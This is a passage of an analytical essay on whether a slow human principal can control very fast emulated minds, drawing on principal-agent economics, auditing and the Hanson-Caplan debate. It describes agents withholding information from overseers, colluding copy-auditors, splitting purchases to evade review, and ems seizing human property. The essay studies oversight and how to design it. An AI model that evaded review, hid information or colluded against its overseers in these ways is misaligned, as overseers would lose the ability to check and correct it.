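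Letters and recorded messages can keep a friendship alive, but they may not be enough to start one. *Magic of synchronous conversation*, a short online essay, argues that live conversation is more collaborative than people realise, and that something is lost when people take turns at a distance. A World Economic Forum video offers modest evidence for this. It describes a Stanford experiment in which 72 people worked in pairs, half of them in person and half over Zoom. The in-person pairs switched speakers more often, felt more cooperation and did better at the tasks. Video calls differ from in-person meetings in more than delay, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of delay. Still, the delays on Zoom were a fraction of a second, while Maria's friend would wait hours for each reply.

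### Bargaining and influence

A faster em would have its greatest negotiating advantage against a human. While Maria spends ten seconds considering an offer, a kilo-em can read the law, ask a colleague and rehearse its responses to what she might say.

Being slow might occasionally help Maria. The side that can wait more easily usually gets better terms, and a day's delay matters very little to Maria, while the em may have to live through 2.7 years before it gets her signature. In 1994 Hanson suggested that interest rates would seem smaller to fast uploads, which would make investing in the future less attractive to them. If so, an em might concede a lot to avoid a long wait. A commenter on *Subjective relativity* doubts that impatience grows with speed. He thinks how much a mind cares about tomorrow depends on how long it expects to live and how far ahead it can plan. An em that expects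 to last for centuries could put the negotiation aside and do something else.

The em can also buy from another seller, and in an ordinary sale a faster seller will close the deal before Maria finishes reading the offer. Her slowness gives her an advantage only if she owns something the em cannot get elsewhere, such as the only site where two cables meet.

In politics, a debate that takes ems a month is over in 43 minutes. They could propose and pass a law while Maria ate lunch. A commenter on *Video Robin Hanson Uploads Economics 101*, an online discussion of one of Hanson's talks, fears that ems would take humans' property in this way, and that humans "literally cannot think fast enough to stop it". He is right if the ems have already agreed among themselves and can seize the property without waiting for anything slow. But they might not want to, and if a movement needed decades of their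 time to win over other ems, humans would have a week or two to notice it.

Even if humans had time to vote, their votes might not carry much weight. Hanson thinks that giving every em one vote would work badly because ems are easy to copy. He thinks weighting votes by speed seems feasible if ems accept intrusive monitoring. If the same rule covered humans, one kilo-em, which runs 1,000 times as fast as a human, would have as much voting weight as 1,000 humans.

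Humans would have the best chance of being heard on questions that ems themselves settle slowly. If Maria learns on Monday morning that kilo-ems are starting a ten-year debate on a new constitution, she has until Thursday night to change their minds.

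## Ways to bridge the gap

Maria can't keep up with a meeting of kilo-ems. The ems can slow down for her, she can send someone fast enough to attend, or she can write to them if the matter lasts long enough.

### Slowing down for the human

Ems can change speed by moving to different hardware. If Maria's finance manager slows from 1,000 times human speed to human speed for an hour-long conversation, it experiences one hour, and the hardware costs very little. Pausing costs even less, because a paused em needs only memory.

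The larger problem is that the em is away from its colleagues for so long. While it talks to Maria, they live through 1,000 hours, or almost 42 days. If they work 12 hours a day, as Hanson thinks ems might, each does about 500 hours of work. By the time the manager returns, they have settled the questions it left open, perhaps badly.

How much this matters depends on how often Maria calls. Talking for an hour every week takes the em away for 42 days in every 19 years, and talking for an hour every day does so in every 2.7 years. Many firms could tolerate either. But Maria will most want to talk when something important is happening, which is when the em's absence would do the most harm. If all ten ems in a meeting slow down for her, none falls behind the others, but their project falls 42 days behind its rivals, which hurts her firm and therefore her as its owner.

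The manager could avoid the absence by copying itself, so that one copy talks to Maria while the other stays at work. Hanson assumes that in the early em era nobody can merge two copies once they have diverged, so the slow copy has to tell the fast one what Maria said. By the end of the hour, the slow copy's knowledge of the firm is also six weeks old, so it can explain the accounts to her but can't safely promise her anything.

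### Speeding up for the ems

Ems of different speeds have a better option because the slower ones can speed up temporarily. In the firm that Hanson described in 2012, workers do this to meet their faster boss.

When ems that run at different speeds meet, it nearly always makes sense for the slower one to speed up. An em that normally runs at human speed could attend a one-hour meeting of kilo-ems by renting fast hardware for 3.6 seconds. It would pay for one subjective hour, which costs about the same at either speed, and would miss only 3.6 seconds of its usual work. If the kilo-ems slowed to human speed instead, each would miss almost 42 days of subjective time.

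Maria can't move her mind to faster hardware, because it runs only on her brain. The closest she can get is to have someone scan her brain and run the copy at a higher speed.

### Sending a copy

Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the brain. To send a copy and stay alive, Maria needs a scan that is just as detailed but much gentler. If someone invents one, her copy will wake up with her memories and her opinion of the new shop, and it can sit through the meeting at full speed. Maria will pay for one hour of cheap em labour.

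Problems start if the copy stays, because it lives for about 83 years in a month of clock time. If Maria was 45 at the time of the scan, the copy now has 128 years of memories, about two thirds of them from life among ems. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson says an em's useful career lasts perhaps a subjective century, so the copy would also be close to retirement. It may still be fond of Maria, but it has had 83 years to form other loyalties.

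She could instead send a spur, Hanson's word for a copy that does a short task and then ends or retires to a much slower speed. A spur lasts no longer than a subjective working day, and many spur tasks take an hour. One of Hanson's examples is a copy made to stand in line at the motor vehicle office. He expects spurs to do most of the work in the em economy because they cut costs by a factor of two or three, presumably since nobody has to pay for their sleep and leisure.

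Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, explains why short-lived copies would stay loyal. Every copy of a saved em starts with the same motives. If each one works briefly before a fresh copy replaces it, none has time to change. He imagines a state that staffs its army, civil service and police this way. If Maria sends a fresh copy to each one-hour meeting, the copy at the thousandth meeting has had at most an hour to drift from her scan. Maria herself goes on changing, so she would need a new scan every few years.

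A fresh copy also knows nothing about events since the scan. If the scan took place on Monday morning, a copy that wakes on Tuesday morning has 2.7 years of em news to catch up on. Shulman's method is to let one copy learn what the job requires, save it again, and make the working copies from that version. If catching up takes eight hours and Maria wants to attend 100 one-hour meetings, briefing every copy separately would take 900 subjective hours, including the meetings. Briefing one and copying it would reduce the total to 108, and no copy would drift by more than nine hours. The meetings would have to be close together, though, or the briefing would be out of date.

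Hanson replied to Shulman in *Shulman On Superorgs*, arguing that relying on brief copies of a single em would greatly reduce innovation. Copies that adapt to different tasks may have no easy way to combine what they have learned, and an em that is best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist. A copy of Maria that negotiates a lease gets better at it and then ends, so the next copy makes the same beginner's mistakes, perhaps against an em that has negotiated leases for 50 years.

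Maria therefore has to choose between a representative that still thinks as she does and one that knows the business. For a long negotiation, a copy that runs for one clock hour seems a fair compromise. It has 42 days of its own time to learn, and few people change their basic loyalties that quickly.

Whoever writes the briefing has considerable influence over what the copy decides. *The Impact of Running People on Computers* (2013), a short online essay, describes a research method that could also test for this influence. Anyone with a saved emulation can run several copies and give each different information, for instance by assuring one that a claim is true and another that it is false. Maria could let her finance manager brief one copy and the manager's chief critic brief another. If the two copies vote differently on the new shop, their votes depend on the briefing, and she should find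 out which briefing is accurate before she trusts either vote.

### Has Maria taken part?

One answer is that she has, because the copy is Maria in every way that matters. Shulman cites the philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that psychological connection, such as shared memories, is what matters in survival, rather than identity itself. Shulman also cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer thought that the traveller dies. If Maria can survive as a copy, then a vote cast by the copy is hers.

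The other answer is that she has not. The Maria who stayed at home heard and said nothing, and she will learn the result from a report, as she would if she had sent a lawyer. Bryan Caplan would not even grant that a human attended. In his Econlib review, he objects that Hanson tacitly assumes ems are "just as human as you or me".

The survey supports the first answer less than it seems to, because in its scenario only one traveller steps out of the machine. If the scan destroys Maria's brain, her case is similar and she may well survive as an em, but no slow human is left who wants to take part. If the scan leaves her alive, there are two Marias, and Shulman points out that the survey did not cover copies that exist side by side. Only the copy remembers the meeting, so the human Maria has not taken part herself, though she has an excellent representative.

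### A chain of liaisons

Without a copy of her own, Maria could hire other ems as liaisons to carry information and decisions between her and the kilo-ems. Hanson expects ems to gather at speeds about eight times apart, which suggests a chain in which each liaison talks only to its neighbours. The number of steps of eight between human speed and 1,000 times human speed is

log 1,000 / log 8 ≈ 3.3

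So the chain needs three full steps, to speed factors of 8, 64 and 512, and a short fourth step that roughly doubles the speed. Nobody in the chain has to be very patient. When Maria speaks for ten seconds, the liaison next to her, who runs eight times faster, experiences a wait of 80 seconds.

In one hour of clock time, kilo-ems in a single meeting room can hold 1,000 hours of conversation. The table shows how much of it each listener can hear by listening without a break.

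| Listener | Speed factor | Hours heard per clock hour | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liaison nearest the kilo-ems | 512 | 512 | 51% |
| Middle liaison | 64 | 64 | 6.4% |
| Liaison nearest Maria | 8 | 8 | 0.8% |
| Maria | 1 | 1 | 0.1% |

Each liaison has to cut what it hears to an eighth. The liaison nearest the kilo-ems can probably do this by dropping repetition, small talk and routine business. The middle one then has to leave out most of the objections and rejected plans. After the last cut, Maria gets the decisions, perhaps one reason for each, and a few figures.

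Suppose an em at the meeting warns that the landlord of the new shop may double the rent after a year. If each of the three liaisons recognises such a warning as important nine times out of ten, it reaches Maria 73% of the time. At eight times out of ten, it reaches her about half the time.

Maria's instructions are limited in the same way. She can give at most an hour of instructions for every 1,000 hours of work, so the liaisons have to decide whatever she doesn't cover, and they may not decide as she would.

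The chain of liaisons adds little to Maria's delay. If each liaison spends a subjective hour on its report, the news reaches her in eight and a half minutes, which is about six days for the kilo-ems. Her own hour of reading then takes almost 42 days of their time.

The three liaisons together need 584 times as much computing power as an em at human speed, so they cost a little over half as much as another kilo-em. A single liaison that works at full speed and slows down to talk to Maria seems better in most cases. It still has to leave out nearly everything, but only one em has to recognise the warning about the rent, so Maria hears of it nine times out of ten. However, for each hour it spends talking to her, it is absent from work for 42 days of kilo-em time. Two liaisons could cover these absences by taking turns. The chain of three makes sense mainly if changing speed is expensive, or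 if the firm already employs ems at the speeds in between.

A retired kilo-em that has slowed to Maria's speed could also help by explaining how kilo-ems bargain or what they consider rude. However, a month after it retires, its latest news of them is already 83 years old in kilo-em time.

### Writing instead of talking

If they communicate by letter, the em can send Maria a question and do other work until her answer comes. If she takes 10 minutes to read five pages and 20 minutes to reply, a kilo-em waits about three subjective weeks for the answer. That is slow but bearable for a project that lasts several subjective years.

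The em can save time by asking for several answers at once. It might write, "If the landlord accepts, should I sign? If he asks for more, how high can I go? If he refuses, should I look elsewhere?" With three possible responses at each stage, a three-stage negotiation has 27 possible endings and a five-stage one has 243. At a minute each, Maria can consider 27 endings in less than half an hour, but 243 take her about four hours, which is nearly six months for the em. Such instructions suit short, predictable negotiations, but they are no use if the landlord does something that neither Maria nor the em thought of.

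### What it costs to wait

Some decisions will still have to wait for Maria, and the loss depends on what the wait holds up. If the economy doubles every month and investments grow with it, money that sits idle for an hour misses about 0.1% of growth, and money that sits idle for a day misses about 2.3%. If the economy doubled only every ten years, the loss for a day would be about 0.02%. Waiting causes almost no loss when the ems are already waiting for something else, such as the 28-day test on a building's concrete, provided Maria answers before the result comes in.

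Waiting for human decisions does more harm when firms are racing. Suppose two firms are writing the same kind of program, and each needs a subjective year, or 8.8 clock hours. One stops three times to consult its human owner, who takes an hour each time. The other finishes three hours earlier, a lead of four months in the ems' time. If most customers buy from whoever finishes first, the consultations ruin the slower firm. Hanson expects the em economy to eliminate less productive firms and practices more quickly than ours does, so the practice of consulting humans would die out wherever races are common, unless owners accepted the losses.

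A law could remove this disadvantage by making every firm wait, as a stock exchange does when it halts trading for everyone. For example, it could bar mergers from taking effect until a full day of clock time had passed. Some ems might welcome such limits. Hanson lists "overly fast ems" among the likely market failures of their world, and the race for speed in bargaining may be an example. But a limit that suits ems might not help Maria. She would still miss the meeting under a cap of 500 times human speed, even though that cap would halve kilo-ems' hardware costs.

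Competition between countries could undo such a law. Shulman argues that when economies double within weeks, a country with looser rules could soon dominate, and others might drop their own rules to prevent this. He was writing about limits on self-sacrificing groups of copies, but the argument also applies to waiting periods. If a waiting law lengthened a country's doubling time from 30 days to 33, a rival of equal size without the law would be more than twice as large after a year. Shulman suggests that countries that distrust each other could enforce a treaty through joint inspection teams of copies loyal to each side. That might work for waiting periods, since a merger that takes effect too early is easier to detect than a secret weapon.

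Humans could most easily introduce a waiting law while ems still run near human speed. A one-day wait is a minor nuisance to an em running at twice human speed. Once ems run at 1,000 times human speed, the same wait delays a merger by 2.7 subjective years, which gives ems a strong reason to repeal the law.

Without a law, Maria can make others wait only for what she owns. She could lend money on the condition that the borrower gets her signature before any large purchase and gives her a day to reply. Borrowers who can find other lenders will accept only if she charges less. If the borrower isn't in a race, a discount of about 2.3% of the delayed sum should be enough. She could afford to insist on this for one large decision a month, since her money would still nearly double each month.

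## How a principal controls what it cannot follow

If Maria signs one large decision a month and the ems who run her shops make all the others, she may still be in control. The head of a big company approves a small part of what it does and never hears about most of the rest, yet nobody concludes that the staff have taken over. In economics, a principal is a person who has others make decisions on her behalf, and those others are her agents. Here Maria is the principal, and the kilo-em that manages her finances is her agent.

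### The chief executive analogy

The comparison with a chief executive amounts to this argument:

1. A chief executive cannot follow most of what happens in a large firm.
2. A chief executive controls the firm all the same, by choosing people, setting goals and checking results.
3. A human who employs fast ems is in the same position, though she can follow even less.
4. Therefore a human can control fast ems.

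The first premise is hardly in doubt, but the second is true only up to a point. *The Invention of Corporate Governance* (Ma and Shleifer, 2025) lists the ways managers of large companies let shareholders down. They enrich themselves through deals with the company, work too little, spend its money on comforts, and expand it into too many businesses. In 1932 Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means looked mainly to the law for a remedy, while in 1976 Michael Jensen and William Meckling put more weight on private arrangements such as financial incentives. Human courts would be little help to Maria, since a lawsuit that took a year would last 1,000 years for a kilo-em defendant. She would need em courts, or arrangements that work without a court.

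Whether the third premise holds depends on how a chief executive manages to control anything.

### Proposing and approving

In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, Fama and Jensen (1983) asked why so many organisations survive even though their decision-makers do not bear most of the gains and losses. They split a decision into four steps: proposing it, approving it, carrying it out, and measuring and rewarding the results. In Maria's firm, the finance manager might propose a new shop and open it, while Maria would approve the plan and later check the takings.

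Fama and Jensen call proposing and carrying out decisions "decision management", and approving decisions and measuring their results "decision control". They point out that large companies, big law and accounting partnerships, mutual funds and charities all have some kind of board that can hire, fire and set the pay of the top managers. They hypothesise that such organisations survive because they keep the management and control of any one decision in different hands. Their survival suggests that this arrangement works well enough to compete when owners, boards and managers all think at the same speed.

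The division suits Maria because approving a plan takes much less time than making one. Her manager could spend a subjective month comparing sites in 43 minutes of clock time, and she could read a two-page result in four minutes.

However, firms delegate because the staff know details that are hard to pass on. Where judging a decision also requires such details, Fama and Jensen expect owners to delegate much of the control as well. Details are very hard to pass on to Maria, because a ten-minute explanation takes a kilo-em away from its colleagues for a week. By this reasoning, an efficient firm of kilo-ems would leave most of the approving and measuring to other kilo-ems. Maria could still keep the few votes that shareholders usually keep today, on directors, the choice of auditor, mergers and new shares.

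### What chief executives do with their time

*12-Year Study of CEO Schedules Reveals Executives Need to Improve Their Time* (Moore, 2018) describes how Michael Porter and Nitin Nohria of Harvard Business School studied 27 chief executives of large companies between 2006 and 2018. They recorded each executive's time in 15-minute blocks, day and night. In an average week, the executives worked 62.5 hours and had 37 meetings, which took about 72% of their working time. They spent 43% of their time on goals they had set at the start of the quarter and 36% reacting to whatever came up.

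According to Bloomberg Opinion, the executives' assistants kept the records for 13 weeks, and 70% of the meeting time was with subordinates. All 27 executives had attended a Harvard workshop for new chief executives, so they are a small and unusual group. They also misjudged where their attention went. In McKinsey's *How do CEOs manage their time?*, Porter and Nohria say the most common surprise was that executives thought they spent a lot of time with customers, but few did.

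In *CEO Behavior and Firm Performance*, Bandiera, Prat and colleagues (2020) studied a much larger sample, the heads of 1,114 manufacturing firms in six countries. For a week, researchers telephoned each executive or an assistant every morning to ask what the executive planned and every evening to ask what had happened. They recorded 42,233 activities. The executives worked about 50 hours that week and spent 70% of their time dealing with other people. Emergencies took 4%, far less than the 36% that Porter and Nohria's executives spent reacting to events, probably because "emergency" is a much narrower category.

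The average firm in this sample had 1,275 employees. If each works 40 hours a week, together they work 51,000 hours, and the chief executive's 50 hours are about 0.1% of that. Maria can watch the same share of a single kilo-em's life. So if the amount of attention were all that mattered, one human employing one kilo-em would be no worse off than the head of a medium-sized manufacturer.

Chief executives do seem to make a difference with their 0.1%. An algorithm sorted the diaries between two styles. "Leaders" held large meetings with other senior executives and several departments, while "managers" visited plants and saw people one at a time. A style one standard deviation closer to the leader end went with 7% higher sales, after allowing for the firm's labour and capital. Bandiera and colleagues found that a firm's results before an appointment did not predict the new executive's style,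 and that firms improved gradually after appointing a leader. This suggests that the link is not just due to successful firms needing leaders. A leader is not always better, though, and they estimate that 17% of firms have the wrong type for their needs.

The improvement took about three years to appear. If kilo-ems took as long in their own time to respond to new direction, Maria would see the results of a change in 26 hours. But a human chief executive spends thousands of hours of those three years in meetings, correcting people who have misunderstood. Maria would have at most 26 hours for this, and would need to sleep for some of them.

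### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Aghion and Tirole use a model to explain how someone can lose real authority while keeping formal authority.

Suppose Maria and her manager are choosing among several projects that look alike until someone studies them. Each project would bring Maria some profit and the manager some private benefit, such as easier work or a better career. At least one is so bad that neither of them would pick at random. By making an effort, Maria learns what every project is worth with probability *E*, and the manager does so with probability *e*. Maria can always overrule the manager. There are three possible outcomes:

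- If Maria is informed, she picks her favourite project and gets a profit of *B*.
- If only the manager is informed, it proposes its own favourite. Maria approves because she knows of nothing better, and on average she gets *αB*.
- If neither is informed, they do nothing.

The number *α* measures how well their interests agree. In the simplest version, only two projects are worth considering, *α* is the probability that the same one is best for both Maria and the manager, and Maria gets nothing when they differ. Then

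Maria's payoff = *E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × *α* × *B* − her cost of learning

The manager has real authority when it is informed and Maria is not, which happens with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. The table uses *e* = 0.8 and *B* = 100, and leaves out the cost of learning.

| Chance that Maria is informed (*E*) | Chance that the manager really decides | Maria's payoff if interests agree 90% of the time | Maria's payoff if they agree 50% of the time |
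|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 86 | 70 |
| 0.01 | 0.79 | 72 | 41 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 72 | 40 |

Maria has the same right to overrule in every row. When she is informed one time in a hundred, that right adds less than one point to what she would get by approving everything unread, so her payoff depends almost entirely on how well the manager's interests agree with hers. Raising that agreement from 50% to 90% gains her 16 points if she is informed half the time and 32 points if she is hardly ever informed.

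These figures slightly understate the value of delegation because they hold the manager's effort fixed. In the model, an agent works harder at finding good projects when its principal is less likely to overrule it. If *e* rises from 0.8 to 0.98 as Maria withdraws, her payoff with 90% agreement is 88, more than the 86 she got by paying attention. With 50% agreement it is about 50, still well below 70. So Maria may lose nothing by being slow if her manager wants nearly what she wants, but she may lose a great deal if it doesn't.

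Aghion and Tirole show in a footnote that a principal can sometimes block the worst projects. If one project would lose her money, she can refuse to sign anything until the manager proves that its proposal is not that one. This works only if the proof is easy to check, such as a signed lease. A 400-page forecast would take Maria over 13 hours to read at two minutes a page, and the kilo-em would experience that wait as a year and a half.

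A principal's formal authority can also make its agent secretive. In the model, when their interests differ a lot, a subordinate may withhold information from its boss because a better-informed boss overrules it more often. An agent with its own right to decide doesn't have this reason to withhold information. Maria might therefore learn more from managers she cannot overrule, though she could do less with what she learned.

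### A review every 83 years

The review interval is the clock time between successive occasions when a principal checks an agent and can change course. Even with monthly reviews, a kilo-em lives for about 83 years between one review and the next. If a useful career lasts a subjective century, as Hanson thinks, Maria would hardly ever review the same manager twice.

Suppose the manager of Maria's savings steals 0.8% of the fund every subjective year. The table shows how much is gone by the time she looks, ignoring growth.

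| Review interval | Time the kilo-em lives through | Share of the fund gone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 42 days | 0.1% |
| 1 day | 2.7 years | 2% |
| 1 week | 19 years | 14% |
| 1 month | 83 years | 49% |
| 3 months | 250 years | 87% |

In an economy that doubles every month, a fund that loses half its value to theft ends the month about where it began. Maria might think her savings were safe until she saw that everyone else's had doubled. Comparing her fund with similar ones is therefore one of the best checks she has, because it takes her a minute however much has happened. Fama and Jensen give share prices the same role in ordinary companies, as a public summary of many internal decisions.

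Daily reviews would be much better. They would come every 2.7 years in the manager's time, which is more often than most countries hold general elections. To match a board that meets every quarter, Maria would need to hold a review every 2.2 hours, day and night.

Frequent reviews also make it easier to change course. Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement in which the agent starts without asking and the principal can stop the work later, though stopping does some harm of its own. The principal then steps in only when letting the work continue would do more harm than stopping it. An hour after the manager approves a bad shop, Maria may only need to cancel the lease. A month later, the shop may have opened, moved twice and trained three generations of staff, so she would put up with much more harm from it before she intervened.

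### Tools that need little of Maria's time

People who employ AI agents face a milder form of this problem. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, give the example of a researcher whose AI secretary handles dozens of messages an hour. If she approved every reply, she would have no use for the secretary. They propose that she set rules beforehand, including when the secretary must stop and ask, and inspect the records afterwards. They take this from the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who divided the supervision of automatic machinery into planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. As machines do more by themselves, a supervisor's useful work shifts to planning and teaching before a task and learning after it.

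Baum and colleagues argue that human delegation works partly because a manager can ask a subordinate, "Do you see why this matters?" and correct a misunderstanding in conversation. They doubt that this works reliably with AI agents. It should work with an em, which has a human mind and remembers a human life. But if Maria checks the kilo-em's understanding on Monday, 19 years will have passed for it by the following Monday.

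**Choosing the agent.** Since a slow principal depends so heavily on shared interests, choosing the right em matters more than anything she does later. Copying makes this choice easier. Hanson imagines that trillions of copies of a few hundred people make up most of the em population, so everyone knows what "George" is like without having met this particular George. If 1,000 Georges had already managed money for a full career and 20 had stolen some, Maria would put the risk at about 2%. No human employer has such good evidence about a job applicant. Hanson also mentions loyalty tests. Maria could run one by giving copies of George a chance to steal in a virtual office, although a George who suspected a test would presumably not steal. A test of the saved George is also weaker evidence of how he would act after 83 years in the job, so records of whole careers are worth more.

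**Paying the manager.** A share of the profits gives the manager a reason to prefer the projects that Maria would prefer. A kilo-em would experience 1,000 years while waiting for a bonus at the end of the calendar year, so software would have to pay the bonus every 8.8 hours, which is a year for the em. When the manager retires and slows to Maria's pace, it may need an income for years of clock time. If she pays that pension herself and can cancel it for fraud, she has years to find the fraud.

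**Budgets.** Payment software can enforce a spending limit on an em of any speed. If the manager may spend only 2% of the firm's money before the next review, it can waste no more than 2%. But with monthly reviews, that 2% has to last 83 subjective years, so a tight budget is workable only with frequent reviews. Maria could instead allow a fixed sum per subjective year and have the software freeze payments if the firm's cash fell below some level. The freeze would catch a disaster quickly but could miss a slow decline.

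**Vetoes.** A manager that makes one major decision a month in its own time makes 33 in a day of clock time. Reviewing them at 20 minutes each would take Maria 11 hours. She might review only the three most important, but somebody has to choose them, and the manager has an interest in which ones are chosen. A rule such as "every merger, and every purchase above a million dollars" gives the manager less influence over what she reviews, though it can still avoid review by splitting a large purchase into small ones.

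**Prediction markets.** Maria could also get advice from a prediction market, where traders bet on future events. Hanson was a pioneer of such markets. If a contract that pays one dollar when profits rise sells for 70 cents, traders put the chance at about 70%. To decide whether to open a new shop, Maria could set up one market on next month's profit if the shop opens and another on the profit if it does not. Once she decided, she would cancel all bets in the market whose condition was not met. Kilo-ems would trade in both markets, so the prices would draw on years of their research, and Maria could compare them in seconds.

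But the prices could mislead her. If traders expect her to open shops only when business is good, profits will look higher in the market where the shop opens, even if the shop itself adds nothing. The manager could also bet its own money to push a price, though traders who knew better would profit by betting against it. And the market can only forecast something that someone measures, so Maria still needs an honest report of the profit.

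### Who checks the auditors?

The principal can hire kilo-ems to check the manager's books as fast as the manager writes them. One auditor for every ten workers would add about 10% to the wage bill. Whoever sends out the bills should not receive or record the payments, so that theft requires two people to collude. Fama and Jensen take this simple precaution from accounting, and it works at any speed. They also note that colleagues learn a lot about each other simply by working together, and that a good system of control collects what they know.

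Auditors would be better at catching theft than at catching bad judgement. Aghion and Tirole point out that when everyone knows in advance what counts as wrong, as with embezzlement, more checking simply makes the agent behave better. But nobody knows in advance which site is best for a shop. To tell whether the manager chose the site Maria would have wanted, an auditor has to understand both the business and Maria, and use the same kind of judgement as the manager.

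Auditors are agents too, so Maria needs some reason to trust them. Ordinary companies face this problem with outside directors, who are supposed to supervise managers but might side with them instead. Fama and Jensen answer that most outside directors hold senior jobs elsewhere, and their careers would suffer if control broke down. Career concerns could also keep auditors honest among kilo-ems. Em investors need honest auditors as much as Maria does, and they can check an auditor's record at full speed, so she would benefit from the reputations they enforce. She could not count on this in a fraud that harmed only humans, because em investors would have less reason to care.

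Copies make the problem harder. Suppose each auditor catches 80% of frauds. If three auditors make unrelated mistakes, all three miss a fraud only 0.8% of the time. If they are copies of one em and overlook the same things, the three together still miss 20%. Auditors who are copies of the manager are even worse, because the manager can guess what they will overlook and they may accept the same excuses it used to justify the fraud to itself. The manager and its auditors could also protect each other without communicating.

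Maria should therefore insist that her auditors come from different original people than the managers they check, and preferably from different originals than each other. A few hundred originals should be enough. A copy of the manager saved before the manager took the job could still be a useful adviser, because it would know which tricks the manager was likely to try and could tell the auditors where to look.

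She can also test the auditors herself. If she slips ten false invoices into the accounts and the auditors report nine, they are probably reading the accounts. She knows which invoices are false because she wrote them, so she does not need to think as fast as the ems she is checking. The test would not reveal an auditor that reports fraud by strangers but not by a friend.

### Where the analogy fails

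A chief executive and Maria may both see a thousandth of what goes on, but the chief executive can choose which thousandth while there is still time to act on it. In IESE's *Time check* (2019), Nohria advises executives to leave part of the day unscheduled and walk the halls, so that they notice events as they happen. He says an executive who sees someone leave a meeting looking unhappy should stop by that person's office and ask. That walk might take a minute, which is almost 17 hours for a kilo-em, and the problem that upset the kilo-em may be over before Maria has stood up.

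Aghion and Tirole's model shows what this freedom to choose is worth. Suppose a firm faces 100 decisions, one of which is worth as much as the other 99 together, and its principal has time to study only one. A chief executive who can identify the most valuable decision studies it and is informed about half of what is at stake. If the decisions go by before Maria can tell which one matters most, she might as well pick at random, and on average she is informed about 1% of what is at stake. With an agent that is informed 80% of the time and agrees with its principal half the time, the chief executive gets 70 and Maria gets 41, as in the table above, even though both study one decision in 100.

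Maria should do somewhat better than that in practice. A rule that requires her signature on every merger helps her find the decisions that matter, if the firm can wait for her. She also has time to choose when a project has to wait for slow physical work.

A chief executive who might walk in at any moment also influences people she never visits. Maria can recover part of this effect. Each day, software could show her ten minutes picked at random from the firm's recordings, and a manager that feared losing its pension would have to behave as though she might see anything it did. Random checks would make the manager more honest, but they would not help with honest mistakes, because a mistake would have affected the firm for years by the time Maria saw it.

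So the third premise is false as it stands. Like a chief executive, Maria sees little, but she is much less able to look closely at the right moment. She can make up for some of this with well-chosen agents and independent auditors, if their interests are close to hers.

### Hanson's single fast boss

Hanson's ems would solve their own control problem by making the boss faster than everyone else. His 2012 talk starts with an ordinary firm of 341 people, in which every four workers have a boss, every four bosses have a boss above them, and so on. Hanson says senior managers in a human firm spend most of their time in meetings and still struggle to coordinate. In his em firm, a single fast boss replaces the top 21 managers, which removes the need for meetings among them, and the 64 junior managers stay.

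During the staff's 40-hour week, this boss has 840 hours of its own. It could spend 13 of them with each of its 64 junior managers. A human chief executive who tried to see all 64 in a 50-hour week would have 47 minutes for each. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the extra speed raises *E*. The boss can learn enough about most of the important decisions to use its right to overrule.

If Maria owned this firm, she would most need to control the boss, who decides what to sell. But the boss would also be the fastest mind in the firm, and harder for her to follow than the workers who stack the virtual shelves. Suppose the boss is a kilo-em, so the workers run at about 48 times human speed. Between monthly reviews, the workers would live through four years and the boss through 83.

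She would also lose her best sources of information. Fama and Jensen expect the board of a large company to include several top managers, because each can tell the board what the others are doing. If one boss replaced the 21 managers, Maria would have nobody else at that level to ask. Her auditors could question the junior managers, but those managers report to the boss and know only their own part of the business.

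Fama and Jensen also predict that when the same few people both propose and approve a firm's important decisions, those people tend to end up owning its shares, as in a family business, because outsiders have little protection. Hanson's boss does the work of 21 managers and could save 21 salaries to buy the shares. By this reasoning, the boss would come to own most of the firm, and humans like Maria would have to lend it money or invest somewhere else.

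## Whether human owners would stay in charge

Humans as a group might own nearly all em firms, even if no human can follow what any one of them does. Bryan Caplan thought ownership would keep humans in charge, and he and Hanson argued about it on their blogs in the summer of 2016.

### The exchange of 2016

Hanson compared humans in the em era to today's foragers and subsistence farmers, whom the industrial world has marginalized. In his review on Econlib, Caplan asked readers to suppose that these groups owned 90% of the industrial world's financial assets and housing. He wrote that nobody would then call them marginalized, even if none of them ever ran a company or sat on a board. In his view, ems would dominate humans no more than a company's ordinary workers dominate its shareholders.

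In a comment under the review, Hanson told a reader that controlling ems would not always be easy, and asked him to consider "how much 'control' stockholders have today over public firms". In his longer reply on Overcoming Bias, he granted that humans could own most of the em world for a while and so direct how its spare resources are spent. He said he had written of humans being sidelined because people at his talks complained that humans would no longer be at the centre of the action, even when they understood who would own everything.

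Caplan thought the complaint was silly. In a second post, he asked whether it makes sense to feel bad for the majority shareholders of General Motors because they do not assemble cars themselves.

Both men could be right, because an owner can be in charge of some things and not others. Maria might decide how to spend her dividends but have no influence over what her firms invent, how they treat their staff or which laws they lobby for. Humans would be rich and in control, as Caplan expected, only if they had that influence as well as the dividends. They could also lose their property altogether, which Caplan argued would probably happen in Hanson's scenario.

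### How much shareholders control

The comparison with General Motors depends on someone owning a majority of the company, because a majority owner can replace the directors. Many large companies have no such owner. In 1932, Berle and Means concluded that managers controlled 44% of the 200 largest American companies outside banking, because the shareholders were too scattered to act together. The companies that managers controlled held 58% of the group's wealth.

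Scattered shareholders have little reason to monitor a firm closely. Someone who owns a thousandth of one per cent of it does all the work of studying a proposal but gets only a thousandth of one per cent of any benefit. Owning shares in many firms is safer than owning shares in one, but it leaves less time for each. If Maria owned shares in 1,000 em firms and spent one eight-hour day a month on all of them, she would give each firm 29 seconds for every 83 years that its kilo-ems lived through.

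A human owner could let someone else vote for her. *Liquid Democracy* (Hall, 2025) discusses systems in which people can vote themselves or give their vote to someone they trust, and some of its examples come from shareholder decisions. Participation has been low, and a few people have ended up with many of the votes.

Small shareholders sometimes win. In 2021 the investment fund Engine No. 1, which owned about 0.02% of the oil company ExxonMobil, got three of its candidates elected to the board. It won because several very large funds, which vote on behalf of millions of savers, supported it. The campaign took about six months. If ExxonMobil's managers had been kilo-ems, they would have had 500 years to prepare their defence or change the rules for electing directors.

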